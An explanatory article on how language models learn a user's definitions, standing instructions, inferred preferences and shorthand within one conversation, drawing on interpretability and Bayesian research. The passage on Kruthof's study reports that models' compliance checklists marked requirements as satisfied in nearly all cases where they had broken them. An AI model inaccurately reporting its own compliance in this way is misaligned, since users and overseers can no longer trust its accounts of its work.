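# How language models learn a user's definitions, conventions and preferences during a long conversation

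## What can a model learn about its user within one conversation?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly computing which piece of text should come next. The result depends on both the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training before any user arrives, and its context, all the text the model is given when it writes a reply. A conversation doesn't change the weights, but the model can still pick up a user's private terms, keep to a format the user asked for and stop doing things the user dislikes. Such a change in behaviour, caused by the context while the weights stay the same, is called in-context learning.

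A user might spend an afternoon editing a report with a model. Early on, the user writes that "wave one" will mean the March survey, and later asks for no bullet points. The user never says how replies should begin, but whenever the model returns a paragraph, the user deletes its opening sentence and pastes the shortened version into the next message. Sixty messages in, a model that had learned from all this would use the term correctly, write in prose and get to the point in its first sentence. But the user conveyed these three things differently, through a definition, an instruction and repeated edits, and a model can learn one and miss another.

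### What happens at each turn

A thread is one continuous conversation, and a turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software sends the model the whole thread so far, with the new message at the end. The model writes a reply and retains nothing, so at the next turn the software sends everything again, plus that reply and the user's next message. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, calls each request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* likewise has developers send the full history every time.

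An example on the University of Cambridge's teaching page *Keeping track of information* prompts GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to say more about "point 1" of an earlier answer, but leaves that answer out of the request. The model replies with a question about what "point 1" refers to.

Bryson (2026), in *A Diary It Rereads Every Time*, compares the thread to a diary that somebody hands to the model at the start of every request. Developers may write the model's earlier replies themselves, and as Batitskaia (2026) points out in *A model remembers nothing*, the model will carry on as if those words were its own, since it has nothing to check them against. The model can therefore learn about its user only from what enters the thread. If the user with the report had cut the opening sentences in a word processor and never pasted the result back, the model could not have learned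 from the edits.

Some newer services store the thread on the model developer's servers, so an application needs to send only the latest message. This reduces traffic, but the model still processes the whole conversation. OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input, and Batitskaia describes how Anthropic's servers reassemble the whole conversation before the model answers. Providers also lower costs by reusing the results of earlier computation, but the earlier text remains part of the model's input.

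Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, but that reasoning isn't always available at the next turn. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's developer interface keeps it by default for recent models and removes it for most older ones. If a model works out in its reasoning at turn 12 that the user dislikes slow openings, and the software then discards that reasoning, the model has to infer the preference again from the user's edits at turn 13.

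The length of a thread is limited by the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once. Tokens are the units in which models read and write, and each may be a single character, a whole word or part of a long one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. The window must hold both the thread and the reply being written. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for many older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google Cloud's *Long context* gives one million as the standard for Gemini, Google's family of models.

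These windows are much larger than an ordinary conversation. If each turn of the editing session came to 500 words, the thread at turn 60 would hold about 30,000 words, or 37,500 to 50,000 tokens on Google's estimate. That is at most a twentieth of a million-token window. So unless the user has pasted in very long documents, the sentence about bullet points is still in the window, word for word, at turn 60. When a thread outgrows the window, the software drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary; Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes the Claude app summarising earlier messages. Even when the text fits, the model may not use it well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

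Learning within a conversation is different from retraining and stored memory, which people also describe as a model "remembering" them. In retraining, a developer changes the model's weights, which alters the model for everyone who uses it later. OpenAI says it does not train on data sent through its API without explicit consent. Stored memory is a feature of the surrounding software, which saves notes about a user and adds them to the text the model reads in later chats.

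### Four things a thread can teach

A definition is the plainest thing a model can learn about its user, because the user states it in the conversation. The model must be able to apply the definition as well as repeat it. If the user has defined "wave one" as the March figures and writes "take wave one out of the chart", the model should remove those figures and leave the others. Researchers also commonly call the first round of any repeated survey its first wave. If the report later cites somebody else's survey with a first wave, the model should keep the two meanings apart, or ask when it cannot tell which one the user means. In *RankJudge* (2026), a system that generates test conversations with deliberate flaws, one of the flaws is a chatbot silently picking one reading of an ambiguous question and answering with confidence.

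A standing instruction, such as "No bullet points", is a request meant to apply to every later reply. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) use a restaurant search to distinguish standing instructions from one-time requests. "Find a Spanish restaurant" is complete once the model has found one, while "For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" applies until the user changes or withdraws it. They count a reply as a success only if it follows the standing instruction and answers the user's latest question.

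*RankJudge* also describes how an assistant should follow an instruction about content, such as which audience to write for. The instruction should shape what every later reply includes and leaves out, without the user restating it or the assistant mentioning it. The same standard suits instructions about format. A reply that opens by assuring the user that it contains no bullet points follows the rule but adds an unnecessary sentence.

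When a user deletes the openings of the model's paragraphs without giving an instruction, the model must infer the preference by comparing each paragraph with the user's shorter version. The edits fit several explanations. The user may object to openings that restate the question, to compliments, or to any sentence that comes before the main finding. To succeed, the model must stop writing the unwanted openings and also judge correctly how far the preference extends. A model that went on to remove the introduction from the report itself would have generalized too far from the edits.

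The last kind, shared shorthand, develops through use rather than by announcement. Suppose the user first refers to a chart in the report as "the chart of response rates by region", then "the regional chart", and by turn 40 just "regions", as in "regions needs a new caption". The model has to understand the short form, and it should also use it in its own replies where the user would expect it. It should not coin abbreviations that the user has to decode. "Wave one" started as a definition, but it can become shorthand too, once both the user and the model use it without referring back to the definition.

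### Recalling an instruction and following it

Asking the model about the rule on bullet points is a poor test of whether it has learned the rule. A question such as "what did I say about formatting?" points to the relevant sentence, which the model only has to find and repeat. Following the rule at turn 60 is a different task, because the new request probably doesn't mention format and may well lend itself to a list. The earlier instruction has to influence the whole reply without a reminder.

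Zhu and Yuan tested separately whether a model follows a rule and whether it can restate it. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one rule at the start of a conversation, then asked related questions that never repeated the rule. Some of these questions made the rule harder to follow. For example, a model told to use exactly three bullet points was later asked to explain the pros and cons of each approach. Between turns 3 and 12, they scored whether the model followed the rule on its next task. When it failed, they asked it to restate the rule in a copy of the conversation, so that the question could not remind it of the rule in the scored version.

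Of 875 replies, 79 failed to apply a rule, but in 70 of those cases (88.6%) the model could still state it. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but in the other 32, the model could still state the rule 27 times. A smaller follow-up with the other six models went as far as turn 50. There, every model could restate its numerical rules every time, but only 19 of 24 replies (79.2%) complied with them. All five failures involved counting within the reply, which a model may do badly even when it remembers the rule.

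The gap between restating requirements and following them can be much wider when the user repeatedly asks for changes. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed requirements and then, over six turns, asked for proposals that were more novel, stronger or had one more component. When asked separately to restate the requirements, the models did so with 97.3% accuracy. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of proposals that departed from at least one requirement, even though the model had restated them correctly, ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share was higher for every model.

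These high figures need careful interpretation. The Opus judge classed about nine in ten of these cases as requirements stretched rather than plainly broken, although human raters found some clear violations that an AI judge had missed. The user also asked for more at every turn, so the model may have departed from the requirements partly because it was giving way to the latest request. Forgetting is an unlikely cause because the threads were short, and the largest took up only 6.3% of the model's context window.

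Asking the model whether it has complied does not help much either. Kruthof had the models end their proposals with a checklist of the requirements. The checklists of five commercial models covered 229 departures from those requirements. The models marked the requirement as satisfied in 223 of these cases and flagged a departure in none.

Training experiments suggest the same thing. *StateWise* (2026) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to track which rules were in force as a user added and withdrew them. Both learned to do this almost perfectly, but after this training the Llama model went back to obeying withdrawn rules about twice as often as before, and the Qwen model did so no less often. The paper concludes that "tracking and obeying are separable skills".

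All of these experiments used models older or smaller than the strongest of late 2026, and results vary so much between models that these failure rates are a poor guide to how a newer one would perform. The distinction still matters for testing a model, and it matters most for inferred preferences. The user has never stated these, so the model can't be asked to repeat them, and only its replies can show what it has learned.

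### The report at turn 60

Suppose that at turn 60 the user asks why fewer people answered the June survey than wave one, and that the notes in the thread give four reasons. A good reply might begin, "Fewer people answered in June mainly because the survey went out in the school holidays", and give the other three reasons in the same paragraph, even though four reasons would fit naturally in a list. It would say "wave one" without explaining the term, take the figures for it from the March survey, and not mention the user's rules.

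A weaker reply could make small mistakes that a recall test would never catch. It might open with "Here are the main reasons for the decline", the kind of sentence the user has been deleting all afternoon. It might put the reasons in a numbered list, which avoids bullets but is surely not what the user wanted. Or it might write "wave one (the March survey)", which is correct but needlessly explains a term the user and model have been using for hours.

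At turn 61, the user asks for a checklist that the printer can tick off. Prose wouldn't work as a checklist, but a bulleted list would break the rule. By the standard in *RankJudge*, the model should point out the conflict and ask the user what to do. Many users would prefer that the model treat the request as a one-time exception and return to prose at turn 62.

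## How does a model learn from a conversation without changing its weights?

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so whatever it learns about its user must come from how those weights process the text. Some researchers look for the components inside a model that carry information from earlier text to later text. Others treat the model as a whole and look for an equation that predicts how its behaviour changes as examples accumulate. Most of their experiments use short lists of labelled examples, such as words paired with their opposites, which make learning much easier to measure than a long conversation does.

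### Attention

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds another vector to each one. The model then uses the last token's final vector to compute a score for every token that could come next.

At first, the vector for "one" in "wave one" holds information only about that token and its position. Attention adds information from earlier text. Each layer contains several attention heads. For the token being updated, each head computes a query, a vector that represents what to look for. For that token and every earlier one, it also computes a key, to compare with the query, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. Tokens whose keys match the query more closely receive a larger share of attention. The shares add up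 to 1, so in a longer thread the same total is divided among more tokens. The head multiplies each value by its token's share, sums the results and adds the sum to the vector it is updating.

Training fixes how an attention head computes queries, keys and values, but the text of the conversation determines which tokens match. The same model can therefore interpret "wave one" as the March survey in one conversation and as another user's survey in a different one, without any change to its weights.

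*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a dispute over whether a head's attention is enough to explain the model's reply. The values matter too, since a token with a small share of attention can still have a large effect if its value strongly favours a particular answer. Researchers therefore usually test a head by switching it off or replacing its output and measuring what changes.

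### Induction heads

The simplest way a model can use earlier text is to repeat it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes much of this ability to induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B as the next token.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the user has defined "wave one" and, forty turns later, the model has just produced the token "wave" in a reply.

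1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token just before the one it is updating. At "one" in the user's definition, it copies in information about "wave", so the vector for "one" now also records what came before it.
2. At the new "wave", the induction head computes a query that matches tokens with "wave" recorded as their predecessor. It finds the "one" in the definition.
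3. The induction head copies "one" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

The process takes two layers because the vector for "one" initially contains nothing about "wave". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to look up labels in a list, and the model developed this mechanism. The paper also proved that only 19 numbers govern training in a simplified version. Three of these turned out to be enough for an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the new item attend to the matching label, and the third sends that label to the output.

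The mechanism works even on meaningless sequences. To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a model a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of it. As the model processes the second copy, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. A model can therefore repeat an abbreviation that the user invented earlier in the conversation.

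Copying can also work against the user. If several earlier replies contain "wave one (the March survey)", induction heads will favour repeating the explanation long after the user no longer needs it. Copying the words "wave one" also doesn't explain how a model removes the right figures from a chart.

### Function vectors

A model cannot complete the list "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" by copying, because "dirty" does not appear in it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a small set of attention heads whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the example answers.

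To extract a function vector for opposites, researchers run a model on many prompts that list pairs of opposites and record each attention head's average output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to give the right answer. With the answers shuffled, they replace one head's output at a time with its recorded average and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer. A few heads have a large effect, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector.

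To inject the function vector, researchers give the model a prompt without examples, such as "old →", and add the vector to the model's internal vector at one layer. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model tends to answer "young", as it would if the prompt had included examples.

Injected vectors work better for some tasks than for others. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two small models, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, on questions that each model had answered correctly when given ten examples. The vectors reproduced about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen's when the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, but only between 0 and 50% when it was to identify which words the negation applied to. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may be poor at determining what a negation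 covers, or that answers of several words may be harder to capture in a vector. Most earlier successes involved one-token answers.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). They replaced the output of each type of head with an average, which removes whatever is specific to the current prompt, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they also ran a version that replaced the output of only those induction heads with low function-vector scores, or only those function-vector heads with low induction scores. In that version, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the gap grew with model size.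 In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

Which kind of attention head matters more depends on how researchers measure learning. The 2022 work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure on ordinary documents, induction heads mattered more in the models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. A conversation contains both ordinary prose and something like examples, so induction heads probably still matter there.

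The two types of head may also be related in how they develop. In seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and no heads changed in the other direction. They speculate that copying helps a model learn to represent tasks.

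Some heads that respond to a task make the model worse at it. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (June 2026), Wang gave three small models four examples of a hidden rule, such as "answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B", and a new pair of numbers to label. Some of the candidate function-vector heads supported the right answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed against it. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one combination, the supporting heads and cancellers were so evenly balanced that switching off both groups left the average preference for the right answer almost unchanged.

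The models were poor at these tasks to begin with. The largest gain took the smallest model from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing would score 50%. One group of cancellers opposed the right answer on a number rule but supported it when the task was to name opposites, so cancellers aren't simply defective. Still, the experiment shows that a model can process the examples in a way that favours the right answer and yet give the wrong one, because other heads outweigh that effect. Something similar might help explain why a model can restate a rule without following it, but Wang did not test instructions.

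### Examples as evidence

Knowing which heads carry the information doesn't reveal how many edits it takes before a model stops writing opening sentences. Bayesian inference, the standard mathematical method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, offers a way to estimate this. The calculation begins with the prior odds, which compare the probability that a hypothesis is true with the probability that it is false before any evidence arrives. The evidence then changes them into posterior odds. With logarithms the calculation becomes a sum:

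log posterior odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The evidence ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If every example carried equal evidence, ten examples would move the log odds ten times as far as one. Experiments with language models had found that the benefit of further examples tapers off. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, N:

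log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ (gamma) is the evidence from the first example, and α (alpha) determines how quickly the evidence from each later example shrinks. If α were 0, every example would count equally.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. Each set matched a persona (a personality or outlook) that the model does not normally express. They gave the model up to 128 of these questions as earlier chat turns, with answers that fit the persona, and then asked a new one. They recorded the probability of the answer that fit the persona, averaged over 100 random selections of questions for each setting.

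They also varied activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to strengthen or weaken a trait directly. Steering adds a further term, a·m, to the log odds, where m is the steering strength and a is how strongly the model responds to it. This term doesn't depend on the number of examples, so it works like a change in the prior.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the model they studied most closely, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data across the five sets. The probabilities rose in an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The correlations for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B were 0.97 or 0.98. The fit was looser, at 0.87, for traits the model already expresses readily.

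The 0.98 is impressive, but it comes from a narrower test than it may seem. The researchers tested the equation on steering strengths they had left out when fitting it, not on its ability to predict a new persona from scratch. They also fitted average behaviour over many selections of examples, and a single conversation could differ greatly from that average. Finally, an equation with a Bayesian form can predict a model's behaviour well even if the model computes its answers in some other way.

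We can apply the equation to the user with the report, using invented numbers. Suppose that, before any edits, the odds that this user wants no opening sentence are 1 to 99. The log odds are then the natural logarithm of 1/99, or about −4.6. If γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5, the log odds become −4.6 + 1.5√N, where N is now the number of edits. The corresponding probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

| Edits (N) | Log odds | Probability of "no opening sentence" |
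|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 1 | −3.1 | 4% |
| 4 | −1.6 | 17% |
| 9 | −0.1 | 48% |
| 16 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 25 | 2.9 | 95% |

The first edit adds 1.5 to the log odds. The next 1.5 takes three more edits, and the last 1.5 in the table takes nine. After four edits, the log odds would be about two-thirds of the way to even odds, but the user would probably see little change and might conclude that the model was not learning. The probability passes one half at the tenth edit. Bigelow and colleagues treat this probability as the chance that the model behaves accordingly, so after nine edits roughly half of the replies would still open with an unwanted sentence.

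The prior matters as much as the evidence. If the odds had started at 1 to 9, perhaps because the user had already asked for short replies, the log odds would have started at −2.2 and the third edit would have taken the probability past one half. Steering that added 2.4 to the log odds would have had the same effect.

### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The paper tests the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin and then generates tosses 51 to 99 itself. Its forecast for toss 100 should equal, on average, its original forecast for toss 51. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so if the average forecast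 drifts, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4. After seeing 50 results like coin flips, most models stayed close to the Bayesian standard when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100 more, departures from it were common. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a simple diagnostic task written in words. All of these models are now old, and the researchers used artificial data so that they would know the right answers.

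Chlon, Khamis and colleagues replied in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025). They accept that models are not exact Bayesian reasoners, since reordering the same examples can change a model's answer even when the order should not matter, but they ask how much this reduces accuracy. They compared two Qwen2.5 models' forecasts after 256 random symbols with the exact Bayesian forecast. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the smaller model's prediction loss was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the exact forecast's, and the larger model's was 0.011 bits higher. These differences are small compared with the one-bit loss from forecasting a fair coin toss. The figures come from forecasts smoothed slightly by mixing in 1% of an even guess.

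Chlon and colleagues also checked whether a simpler method, forecasting only from the frequencies seen so far, could explain the results. That method gives zero probability to a symbol that has not appeared yet. The models gave such symbols some probability, and with few examples their forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since a model can break the exact rules and still predict almost as well as a system that follows them. The equation from Bigelow and colleagues itself departs from the ideal, because each new example adds less evidence than the last. They compare it with an optimal Bayesian learner, which would count every example in their setting equally. In the invented case, such a learner would gain 1.5 from every edit and reach 80% after four edits instead of sixteen.

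### The gradient-descent account

According to a rival account, in-context learning resembles gradient descent, the method developers use to train a model. In training, a program measures the error in the model's prediction and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Under this account, a model with fixed weights can compute the effect of such adjustments while it processes examples.

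An invented calculation shows how attention could do this. The examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the new input is 3. A simple learner predicts w times the input, starting with w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises w by 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 1, so the learner predicts 3. An attention head can reach the same prediction without storing w. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, which gives 3 and 6, then multiplies each earlier answer by the matching result and adds them to get 3×2 + 6×4 = 30. Scaling this by 0.1 also gives 3. A second step of gradient descent would raise the prediction to 4.5, closer to the correct answer of 6.

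The head in this calculation uses a simplified form of attention, in which the shares don't have to add up to one. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) shows that one layer of this kind can carry out one step of gradient descent, and that small transformers trained on this type of problem end up with weights that match the construction. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews later results in which each additional attention layer performs another step.

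A Google Research team extended the idea to contexts of any kind. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a layer in which attention feeds into a small network with its own weights. If someone deletes the user's definition of "wave one" from the context, the output of attention changes. Dherin and colleagues prove that a specific change to the network's weights would compensate exactly for the deletion:

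ΔW = W(A₁ − A₀)A₀ᵀ / ‖A₀‖²

In this formula, W is the network's first set of weights, A₁ is the output of attention with the definition present, and A₀ is the output without it. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A₀‖ is the length of A₀. The model never makes this change to its weights, but its output is the same as if it had. The change varies with the token the model is processing, so no single altered set of weights exactly represents the definition.

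They show that adding context one token at a time corresponds to a series of such changes in the form of gradient descent. But they note that any series of additions to the weights can take that form. They derive a match with ordinary error-reducing gradient descent only for simplified attention with specially chosen weights, though their experiments with trained models on similar number problems also suggest a match. A definition such as "wave one" has no example answers from which to calculate an error, so it is unclear what the gradient descent would improve.

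The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts can both be true, because the first describes which answer a learner should reach and the second describes a way of computing answers. *Context Collapse* reports that trained transformers can also imitate ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line that gives the same answer as Bayesian inference under common assumptions.

### From lists of examples to conversation

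Applying these results to a real thread requires some large assumptions. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the examples were answers attributed to the model itself, and all of them fitted the persona. When a user deletes an opening sentence, the evidence comes from the user, and the model's original paragraph, with its unwanted opening, usually stays in the thread. The invented calculation counts each edit as one more consistent example. In practice, a correction might count for more, or the uncorrected paragraphs might act as evidence for keeping the opening.

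Order also matters in conversation. A user who asks for bullet points and then for none wants something different from a user who makes the same requests in reverse, but an equation that only counts examples gives the same result for both. The Bayesian treatment in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explicitly assumes that examples could come in any order without changing their probability, and the tests by Falck and Chlon and their colleagues use data of that kind.

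The experiments on function vectors mostly use demonstrations, whereas users state their definitions and standing instructions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that models use different, partly overlapping mechanisms for instructions and demonstrations. The evidence on function vectors therefore probably applies better to the edits than to the rule about bullet points.

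Format matters even for demonstrations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same task from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found almost no similarity between the two sets. In one test, where Llama-3.1-70B had to give the opposite of "salty", the vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. They also found other heads that represent the task more consistently across formats, but these had a weaker effect on the answer. If edits work similarly, a model that has learned to shorten paragraphs might still write slow openings in chart captions.

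The experiments also simplify what the model has to learn. Bigelow and colleagues mostly measured a single "yes" or "no" and compared one persona with its absence. The user's edits, however, fit several explanations, and the model has to choose among them while writing a whole reply. Even if it has a high probability of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, it may still write the wrong first sentence.

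The remaining uncertainty is how model size affects this learning, though larger models may need fewer examples. The comparison of induction and function-vector heads covered models only up to 7 billion parameters, but Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. If γ in the invented case were 3 instead of 1.5, the probability would pass one half at the third edit instead of the tenth.

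## Can a user give a word a new meaning that lasts?

Most words a user might define already have a meaning that the model learned in training. If a user writes that "wave one" means the March survey, for example, the model has probably seen the phrase used for the first round of many other surveys. In Bayesian terms, the learned meaning is the prior, and the definition has to overcome it each time the word comes up. The strongest current models nearly always use the new meaning when the definition comes directly before the question. It is much less certain that a definition will last through a long conversation, partly because something the user says later can weaken or even reverse it.

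### Following a stated definition

A few years ago, larger models were worse than smaller ones at accepting a new definition. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry, Redefine, has items such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which fits the new definition, and 3. In every series of models, the smallest scored above chance and the largest did worse than the smallest. In more than half of the series, the largest did no better than guessing. The entry was based on the hypothesis that larger models are more confident of the usual meaning and so have more trouble setting it aside. Most of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions.

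Newer models differ widely on the same 1,244 items. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, report that GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both OpenAI models gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the redefinition changed their answers.

Formal logic may be harder. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) includes seven questions that redefine a logical operator or a circuit component. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each missed one, and Gemini 3 Pro missed two. In one question, "AB" meant "A or B" instead of the usual "A and B", and the models had to simplify AB + A′B, where the plus sign means "or" and A′ means "not A". Under the new definition the expression is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered "B", which is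 correct only under the usual definition. Claude got that one right but rejected a nonstandard definition of a NAND gate and used the textbook one. Seven questions are too few to compare the models, but they show that a model can slip back into the old meaning while it works or refuse the new one from the start.

### When the definition is missing

Wu and Xiao mainly studied what a model does when it never sees the definition. This can happen in a conversation if the software drops the message containing it. The researchers invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. Each question had four possible answers and depended on what the term meant in that setting. The table shows the share of wrong answers on 456 questions when the models did not have the definition.

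| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

A short explanation based on the definition cut the overall error rate from 28.5% to 2.9% for DeepSeek and from 18.2% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Redefined words are risky because the model can give a plausible answer using the usual meaning, with no sign that it lacks the new definition. In a larger set of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash made 168 errors on redefined words. When Wu and Xiao asked each of those questions ten more times, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times in 74 cases. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Across all three kinds of term, asking the model to explain the term from its general knowledge raised its accuracy only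 from 69.9% to 70.8%, while giving it the real definition raised it to 96.6%.

Definitions helped less in real commercial contracts, where they raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the test, since a model wrote the questions and the answer key. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study, most of them chosen because two other models had disagreed about them, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source.

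### The pull of the usual meaning

A model can follow a new definition and still lean towards the old meaning. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) measures this by adapting the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only that definition. The right answer is "forest", but "hospital" fits the usual meaning of "doctor". A control prompt gives the same definition to a neutral word, such as "class", and keeps the same two candidate answers.

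With the control prompt, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct rated "forest" about 19 million times as probable as "hospital". When the defined word was "doctor", the ratio fell to about 3,000, though the model would still have answered correctly. All 11 models in the study, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, showed the effect on average, and the ratio typically fell by a factor of 4 to 15. The effect was weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. It was stronger where the model more strongly preferred the usual answer to begin with, except for words redefined as their opposites.

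For those opposites ("small" means "big"), Wang also looked for what would restore the margin in five of the smallest models. Copying the model's internal activations from the control prompt into the "small" prompt restored nearly all of it. This required copying at three places: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the same word in the later question. When the activations for the new meaning came from a different definition, copying restored less of the margin in all 142 cases. The usual answer still became less likely, but support for the correct one fell even more. A model therefore has to carry the new meaning forward to the point where it answers, as well as suppress the old one.

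Wang points out that a definition is a rule rather than ordinary evidence. When a user defines a word for one document, the model should ignore the word's usual meaning wherever the definition applies. If someone only reports seeing a word used oddly, it is reasonable to weigh the report against everything else known about the word.

Using a word repeatedly in its new sense might strengthen the definition. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that enough examples of familiar words in new roles could reorganize a model's internal representations of them. When the words were already closely connected, like the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared, but the one learned in training remained dominant.

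### One later sentence can reverse a definition

A user keeps talking after giving a definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) tested the effect of a single extra sentence. They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 30 common words, which make 870 ordered pairs because reading "letter" as "mouse" is a different instruction from reading "mouse" as "letter".

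They first checked that the definition worked by itself. For example, they told the model to interpret the word "letter" as "mouse", then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all 870 word pairs, the expected word (here "mouse") had a probability of 18% without the definition, and the redefined word ("letter") had 0%. With the definition, the redefined word rose to 59% and the expected word fell to 2%.

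Then they inserted a sentence between the definition and the unfinished sentence, without saying what it was for. Its effect depended on how it related to the definition. In the examples below, the definition is always that "letter" should be read as "mouse".

| Relation | Example of the inserted sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing: uses the word as defined | "The letter eats crumbs." | Almost none; the model still prefers "letter" |
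| Contradicting: suggests the opposite definition | "The mouse came in an envelope." | The preference flips to "mouse" |
| Competing: calls the animal by its usual name | "The mouse eats crumbs." | The preference flips to "mouse" |
| Compatible: uses the defined word in its usual sense | "The letter came in an envelope." | "Letter" becomes less likely, but the preference does not flip |

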